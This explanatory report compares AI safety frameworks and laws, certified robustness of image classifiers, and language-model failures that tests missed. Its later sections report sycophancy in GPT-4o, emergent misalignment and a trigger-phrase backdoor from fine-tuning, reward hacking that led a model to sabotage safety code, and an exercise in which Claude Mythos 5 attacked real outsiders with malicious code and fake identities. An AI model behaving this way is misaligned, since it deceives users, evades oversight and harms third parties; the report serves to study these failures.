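The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds. The first is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The third is an AI system with extensive access to sensitive assets that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is a model that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields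 such as weapons development, energy and AI itself, though Anthropic currently evaluates models only on AI research.

Anthropic treats these four as a minimum. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain how it chose which threats to assess. Readers can then question the choice, but the policy does not set out a procedure for finding new threats. Anthropic expects its safeguards against known kinds of weapons to keep meeting its standard, but writes that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

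OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them even during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

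A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability closely enough to follow the risk.
- The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

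The second criterion is practical because a company can't act on a threshold it can't measure. But it also keeps a risk off the main list when the tests are immature, however serious the risk. Matsui's priorities had a similar effect, since he put the two properties he could prove limits for ahead of algebraic degree.

OpenAI reduces this problem with five Research Categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. The categories include nuclear and radiological threats, acting to undermine safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. Sandbagging could make the results in every other category unreliable, so leaving it out would be a serious gap. OpenAI reviews both lists periodically and describes its subject as "a limited number of AI capabilities".

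Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) "aims to address severe risks" from advanced capabilities. The 2025 version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The April 2026 version merged the last two. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "systematic risk identification", and the company promises to develop the framework "as we identify new and emerging risks". This aim is broader than testing a fixed list, but Google largely decides for itself what counts as a new risk. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment".

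Anthropic's four thresholds cover neither cyberattacks nor manipulation. Google covers both, and OpenAI tracks cyberattacks but not manipulation. Saying that a model is below all of a company's thresholds therefore means something different for each company.

### How manipulation left one list and joined another

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. The 2025 version dropped it and did not keep it even as a Research Category. OpenAI said such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", as quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Mowshowitz was not convinced and wanted at least further research.

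OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The new document names harmful manipulation because the EU's code does. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now has two lists with different purposes.

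Naming manipulation as a threat did not produce a test for it. OpenAI writes that it is still at an early stage in working out how to assess manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable, because the harm depends on how many people a campaign reaches and how they respond. But the EU's code calls for measurable levels of risk for every harm on its main list, and OpenAI's published framework has none for manipulation, which comparing only the names on the lists would not show.

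### The EU's duty to look further

The EU's voluntary code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

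An appendix to the chapter, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four "specified systemic risks": CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Every signatory must assess these for each model the chapter covers. Anthropic therefore has to consider cyberattacks and manipulation for the EU, although its own policy sets no threshold for either.

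Signatories must also search for other risks, in three steps. First, they list risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's many examples include major accidents, damage to the environment and concentration of power. In making the list, signatories must consider past incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and anything relevant from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules.

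Second, the developer examines the nature and possible sources of each risk. The code's "non-exhaustive" list of sources includes 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the number of users. Third, the developer decides which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

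The developer must analyse each risk that qualifies, set criteria for accepting it, and proceed with the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the developer must add protections and assess the model again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. The developer must also describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office, so a regulator can see whether the search was serious.

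The duty still has weaknesses. The developer searches for risks and decides which ones qualify, even though a new risk could delay its product. The code also requires open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours", but as part of analysing risks that the developer has already identified. A team testing for hacking might notice an unrelated danger that nobody had named, but the code does not explicitly require open-ended testing outside the identified risks.

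The AI Office may not be well placed to fill the gap. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments in the most advanced AI and work out what they meant for the Office, and they recommended a special unit to do this.

Changing the four specified risks also takes time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories, who may withdraw at any time, to sign any new version. This makes the search for other risks more important, because it can add a new danger before the code is revised.

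By the code's own terms, following it also "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act, so a developer could follow every step and still, in principle, not comply with the law.

### State laws and a fixed benchmark

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by both size and cause. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

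- give expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's thresholds for harm are much lower than OpenAI's, so an incident that killed 200 people could be catastrophic under the law without counting as severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. But the law also restricts the causes, so a manipulation campaign that did $2 billion of damage would fall outside the definition unless it also involved one of the listed acts. The law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so developers need not plan for dangers that nobody could have foreseen. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but they have no general duty to look for risks outside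 the definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, including its approach to catastrophic risk. In both states, covering a new kind of catastrophe would normally require changing the law.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in twelve hazard categories, from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and unsafe specialist advice. Every chatbot is tested on the same categories, so buyers can compare products. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), Vidgen and colleagues wrote that an early version had only "negative predictive power", meaning that bad results showed a system was unsafe but good results did not show it was safe. MLCommons tests resistance to jailbreaks separately, so a good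 grade for ordinary questions about weapons doesn't show that the chatbot would refuse someone trying to trick it.

| List | What it names | How a category is added | Must the developer look for unlisted risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Company leaders propose a change and the board approves it | No set search, but it must explain its choice of threats |
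| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; five research categories | The company applies its five criteria | Through its own risk assessment |
| Google DeepMind's framework | CBRN; cyberattacks; manipulation; misalignment and AI research | The company issues a new version | Through its own risk identification |
| EU code | CBRN; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation | The AI Office proposes a new text and signatories sign it | Yes, in a set process that it reports to the AI Office |
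| SB 53 | CBRN help; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Change in the law | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Change in the law | No |
| AILuminate | Twelve kinds of harmful answer | MLCommons issues a new version | No |

Weapons of mass destruction appear in every row, and cyberattacks or loss of control in most. The lists influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are complete than it would be if they were independent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria. If the first companies overlooked a danger, later lists based on theirs could easily have left it out too.

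### What an Illinois auditor would attest

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

Laws of this type rely on a framework that each developer writes and publishes, so an auditor would naturally attest that the developer followed its framework. For example, the auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised before release, and whether it added safeguards when a model crossed a threshold.

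Such checks can find problems. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, but an outside auditor might have disagreed.

An attestation of compliance does not show that the framework names the right threats. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In a separate process, outside experts judge Anthropic's reasoning and the overall level of risk. This is mandatory only in certain cases, such as when a Risk Report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

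An audit of MISTY1 in 2014 could have confirmed that Matsui calculated the S-box probabilities correctly and that a product used all eight rounds. Neither check would have revealed the six-round characteristic that Todo found a year later. If the framework promises a search for unlisted risks, an auditor can also check whether the search took place, who carried it out and what the developer did with the results.

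### How these claims differ from a theorem

If its conditions hold, Matsui's limit of 2^-56 applies to every differential and linear approximation, including those nobody has examined. Anyone with the right training can check the proof, and a new discovery cannot make it false.

AI safety evaluations have no equivalent of MISTY1's 2^-56 bound. When testers fail to get an AI model to do something dangerous, that doesn't limit what other testers might achieve. Developers then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's code requires them to leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or attackers get round its safeguards, but it lets them express a risk as a word such as "moderate".

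The code requires a developer to state the foreseeable circumstances in which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. This is something like the theorem's condition that all subkey bits are independent. The developer's reasons can also go out of date when the model, its tools or its users change, whereas Matsui's result still holds for the cipher he described.

The AI lists are broader than the theorem in one respect, because they cover a harm however someone brings it about. If a new jailbreak gets a model to help with a chemical weapon, that harm is already on the list, even if nobody had imagined the method. The theorem is limited to two properties, so an attack that uses a third falls outside it.

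But naming a harm doesn't provide evidence about every route to it. Readers could see from the wording of Matsui's theorem that it did not cover integral attacks. A list of harms that includes "chemical weapons" doesn't show which methods the evaluators tried, so readers have to look in the test report.

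## What does a robustness certificate for an image classifier leave uncovered?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. For a given picture, researchers can sometimes prove that no sufficiently small change will alter the label. Like Matsui's limit, such a proof covers changes nobody has tried, but only changes of one kind.

The proofs are a response to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel them. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered images. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later defeated most practical defences.

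A proof needs a precise measure of how much an image has changed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary image files store these numbers in steps of 1/255. Researchers mostly use two measures:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in 150,528 dimensions.

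An L2 limit of 1 allows one number to change from 0 to 1, a hundred numbers to change by 0.1 each, or all of them to change by about 0.0026. An L-infinity limit of 4/255, common in tests, allows every number to change by up to four steps. A classifier can therefore be safe within one limit and unsafe within the other.

### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier, called the base classifier, and build a new one around it:

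1. Add random noise to every number in the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the base classifier label the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The new classifier then gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

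R = (σ/2)(Φ^-1(pA) − Φ^-1(pB))

Here Φ^-1(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. R, the certified radius, grows when the noise is stronger or more of the noisy copies get the same label.

Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Φ^-1(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ^-1(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with these probabilities. When an attacker alters the image, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves too. In the worst case, the 1% of wrong answers lie where the moved cloud is most likely to land, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the change and 2.33σ, or 1.16, from the original image. At least 91% of the noisy copies still get the original label after a change of 0.5, and at least 63% do after a change of 1. The original label is certain to keep its majority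 until the change reaches 1.16.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so smoothing works with any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. In this respect the theorem is stronger than Matsui's, which assumes independent subkeys that MISTY1 doesn't have. But each certificate applies to only one image.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, and set pB to 1 minus that bound. They issued no certificate if the bound was one half or less. This procedure leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. It took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

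The table gives their ImageNet results. For each radius, they chose the noise level that certified the most images.

| L2 radius | Images labelled correctly and certified to this radius | Unaltered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes even when nobody is attacking it.

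### Beyond the radius

A radius of 1.16 covers only a slight brightening of the whole image, though it would allow one number to change completely. Brightening all 150,528 numbers by 0.3% of the full range gives an L2 distance of 0.003 × √150,528, or about 1.16, which reaches the limit. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small. The smallest brightening it can store, one step of 1/255 for every number, has an L2 distance of 1.52.

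The certificate therefore doesn't cover this barely visible brightening, but the classifier may still give the brightened image the same label. Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone. For any larger change, some base classifier with the same probabilities would lead to a different label. For uniform brightening, that base classifier judges images only by their average brightness, and a network trained to recognise animals and objects is unlikely to work that way.

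Tests can show how much certificates understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. The share of cases that survived the test attacks was always higher than the certified share, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because only the certified share counted mistakes on unaltered data as failures. The tests also used fixed attacks, so a stronger attacker might have narrowed the gap.

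A certificate for one measure can be converted to another, but much of the protection is lost. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. For this image size, an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes below 0.3%, which is less than one step of 1/255. If every number in the image changes by the common test limit of 4/255, the L2 distance is 6.1, more than five times the certified radius.

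Rotating a picture slightly or shifting it sideways can also change a large share of its pixel values while leaving the content obvious to a person. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates based on these distances are unlikely to cover such changes.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate for every image. In published tests, researchers know the true labels and count only correct answers. Someone using the classifier on new images doesn't have those labels, and can't tell from the certificate whether an image was altered before it arrived. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that subtle-looking changes larger than the certified distance could make classifiers mislabel images and still issue technically true certificates.

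### Does protection carry over to other changes?

A certificate does not show how a classifier handles kinds of change it doesn't cover, but experiments can test this. Two 2019 studies by largely the same group trained classifiers against one kind of change and tested them on others. Both used 100 of the ImageNet categories and adversarial training, which gives no guarantee of robustness.

The first paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), compared five kinds of image change at a range of strengths. Training against strong elastic warping, which bends the image as if it were printed on rubber, improved accuracy on strongly warped images but reduced it against all four other kinds of change.

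The second, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that holds back six kinds of change for testing: elastic warping, JPEG compression distortions, simulated fog, simulated snow, a patterned texture called Gabor noise, and changes limited by their L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. For each kind, a program searches for a version that misleads the classifier. Random snow, for example, had little effect, but snowflakes chosen by the program made the classifier give wrong answers with high confidence.

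Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers. A score of 100 means a classifier resisted a kind of change as well as the best classifiers trained against that kind. The table shows some of the results, with the L2 limits converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Average score on the six held-out changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
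| L-infinity, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, up to 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity up to 16/255 and L2 up to 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Moderate L-infinity training tripled the classifier's score on types of changes held out of training. Stronger training raised the L-infinity score further but lowered the score on the held-out changes. A developer who tested only against L-infinity changes would therefore have chosen the more strongly trained classifier, even though it did worse on average against the held-out changes.

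L2 training carried over better and improved resistance to every held-out change except fog. Training against both measures at once took twice as much computation as L2 training and added only 0.2 points. The best average was far below the scores of classifiers trained for each particular change, which were all above 80.

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released a larger benchmark in a new version of the paper, under the same title. They designed eighteen new kinds of change and chose eight for the main test, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and blocky pixels. They also ran a study with people to check that the changes preserved the content of the images. The main score is the average accuracy on the altered images, so it isn't comparable with the 2019 scores.

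ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 1.6% with normal training, 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training. Despite its 10.0% average, the L-infinity version failed almost completely on images with coloured polygons, getting only 0.7% right, compared with 23.9% for wood-grain patterns. The best model, DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of images, scored 27.7%, although it labelled 86.1% of unaltered images correctly.

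Resistance to L-infinity changes was a poor predictor of resistance to the other changes. One large modern network got every image wrong under L-infinity attack, the standard test, but scored 19.2% on the eight unfamiliar changes. That was almost twice the score of the ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity changes, which did fairly well on the standard test. The two networks differ in size and design as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

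*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews methods meant to protect against several threats at once and finds that their gains "remain limited". Using larger models or combining several models helps, but takes too much computing power to be practical. Outside image classification, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training a malware detector against one family of attacks did not reliably protect it against another. It concludes that robustness is a property of the "model-threat pairing", not of the model alone.

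Researchers now test classifiers against unfamiliar changes more routinely. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) used twelve kinds of attack across three distance measures, as well as common image faults. But all these changes were artificial, and the paper cites earlier evidence that resistance to artificial faults is only weakly related to resistance to natural ones, at least for networks trained from scratch.

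*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 21 classifiers built to resist small L-infinity changes to an image. It concluded that this resistance does not by itself make a classifier categorise images as people do.

### Can the guarantee be widened?

Defenders of certificates reply that a narrow guarantee is still useful because, as with Matsui's theorem, no new attack can make it false. This is an advantage because attackers have defeated most practical defences. A developer can also add other protections against changes that the certificate doesn't cover.

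The best evidence that certificates can improve comes from a second method, which limits the Lipschitz constant, the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a two-way classifier's output is 3 above the point where the label would flip, and the output can change by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance, the label is safe within a distance of 1.5. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit for the whole network, much as Matsui built his limit for MISTY1 from the S-boxes. The product is often much larger than the network's true maximum rate of change, so researchers design layers that preserve distances.

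For years such networks were small and did badly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to train them more efficiently and scaled them to two billion parameters. Their largest model labelled 22.4% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certified L2 radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier model they tested. On 400 of the categories, making the network four times as wide raised the certified share from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Making it deeper than 64 layers did not help.

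In 2019, randomized smoothing reached 37% at the same radius, but it used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and each certificate had a small chance of being wrong. The Lipschitz certificates have no such chance of error, but the new model labels only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, about half the share that DINOv2 gets right.

Certificates are also becoming faster to compute. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the certified radius in a single calculation, instead of running the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each image, and certifies nearly as many images. This could make certificates practical for systems that handle many images, but a faster L2 certificate still covers only changes measured by L2 distance.

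Other work extends the guarantee to new kinds of attack. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapted the method to protect against an attacker who changes the labels in the training data rather than the pixels of an image. Cullen and colleagues also point to certificates for other distance measures, including one for sequences such as text or code, where distance is the number of items inserted, deleted or replaced.

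Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. They call the likely result "security theatre". This objection to how people present and use certificates doesn't undermine the mathematics. Stating the distance measure and radius alongside every certificate would help specialists, but few buyers would know that a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover a 0.3% change in brightness.

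Better mathematics may not remove one limit on widening a certificate. A certificate needs an exact definition of the changes it covers, and Kang and colleagues note that some attacks, such as stickers and fake eyeglasses, are "difficult to even mathematically specify". Users want a guarantee against every change that leaves a picture's content the same in a person's eyes. Nobody has a formula for that set of changes, so researchers certify simpler sets that they can define.

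## Which failures of language models fell outside what was tested?

Language models can produce almost any text, and many can also run programs and use the internet, so developers can't test for everything a model might do. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 correspond to the three ways ciphers with security proofs were broken. In the first, OpenAI knew about a problem but didn't test for it. In the second, researchers found an effect that almost nobody had expected. In the third, a British government institute tested a model's hacking ability and wrongly assumed that the model would attack only the targets in the exercise.

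### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

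*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI had tested the update. OpenAI used sets of standard questions to measure the model's maths, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

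Most of the results were good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had told the staff who tried the model to look for sycophancy, and some of them worried more about changes in tone and style. Even so, some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong.

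OpenAI therefore had good test scores and user approval in favor of the update, and the impressions of a few experts against it. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for this problem because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a measure of success. The update had added those same ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. Running the same test on more users would probably have given the same misleading result.

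Testing each change separately didn't reveal the sycophancy either. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and recent information. OpenAI's early explanation was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI discovered the problem by watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. It was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

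This failure resembles that of cryptographers who knew about higher-order differential attacks on MISTY1 but underestimated them. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in April 2025 without a scientific discovery, had it decided that the problem was serious enough to delay a release.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. The second change is broader because experienced testers can object to problems other than sycophancy, including ones that have no name yet. But managers had just failed to overrule good numbers because of testers' impressions, and the change works only if they are willing to do so.

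A sycophancy test also covers only the situations its designers think of. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. A model could therefore do well on one set of questions and badly on differently worded questions about the same subjects.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples included no harmful advice on other subjects.

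The team then asked the fine-tuned model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some it recommended dangerous actions, and in others it argued that AI should rule humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. This is probably a better estimate of how common the effect was, because the team had picked the eight main questions itself.

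Betley and colleagues used three comparison models to find out what caused this. The first learned from similar requests with secure code, and its answers stayed normal. The second learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had a legitimate reason to ask for the flaws, such as a class on computer security. It showed almost no misalignment. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions behind the code.

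The third comparison model had learned to comply with harmful requests, as a jailbroken model does. It complied much more often than the model trained on insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code would have looked much safer than the jailbroken one on such a test, although it was more likely to give harmful advice to someone who hadn't asked for any.

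The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the user's message. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions without discovering this behavior.

The researchers found the effect by accident, while studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned in training. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Most found the real results very surprising. Harmful advice and fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals were already well-known risks. The discovery was that training on one narrow task could change a model's behaviour on subjects the training did not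 cover. Evaluators in 2024 had little reason to test for this, much as Vaudenay had no published boomerang attack to consider when he designed COCONUT98.

Other groups soon confirmed the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Betley and colleagues published an expanded account in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

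In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of internal activity that changed during this kind of training. Strengthening one pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. The same pattern is active when a model reads text by morally questionable characters. The researchers proposed that the training examples strengthen a character the model had already learned to imitate. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the misalignment.

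*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the training doesn't just teach the model to write bad code. The researchers found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if they penalise changes in other areas. But the broad change fits the training data with a smaller adjustment to the model and is more stable, so ordinary training tends to reach it first.

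All these experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to real conditions. They gave an Anthropic model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training process where the cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made the model's answers look good in tests that resembled chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on tasks with many steps, so a developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

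### The hacking test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To learn what a capable attacker might do with them, AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the instructions did not forbid the models from acting against outsiders or deceiving people, because such rules had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training.

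In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

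According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs (21%). That figure is hard to interpret as a general rate because the runs were not independent of each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. An error in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means in some runs, but Mythos 5 acted the same way in other runs where it had the information it needed.

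AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise while it ran.

Hacking was the right ability to measure, but the evaluation relied on a mistaken assumption about where the model would use it. KASUMI is a fairly close parallel, because its designers considered related-key attacks and expected them to fail. AISI had likewise considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

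On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Anthropic mentions an earlier case in which an autonomous agent whose code had been rejected responded by publishing a personal attack on a software maintainer. Neither of these warnings involved a model attacking outsiders during an official test, but both showed that agents might use unacceptable means to finish a task.

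Similar events at other organisations suggest that people can also misclassify a failure after finding it. One of OpenAI's internal research models took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood this mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone who sees a security problem would naturally strengthen the barriers around a test, but only someone who sees misalignment has a reason to check whether the same model behaves badly elsewhere.

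### Did Mythos 5 mistake real people for part of the exercise?

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. If that had been an honest mistake, giving the model better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

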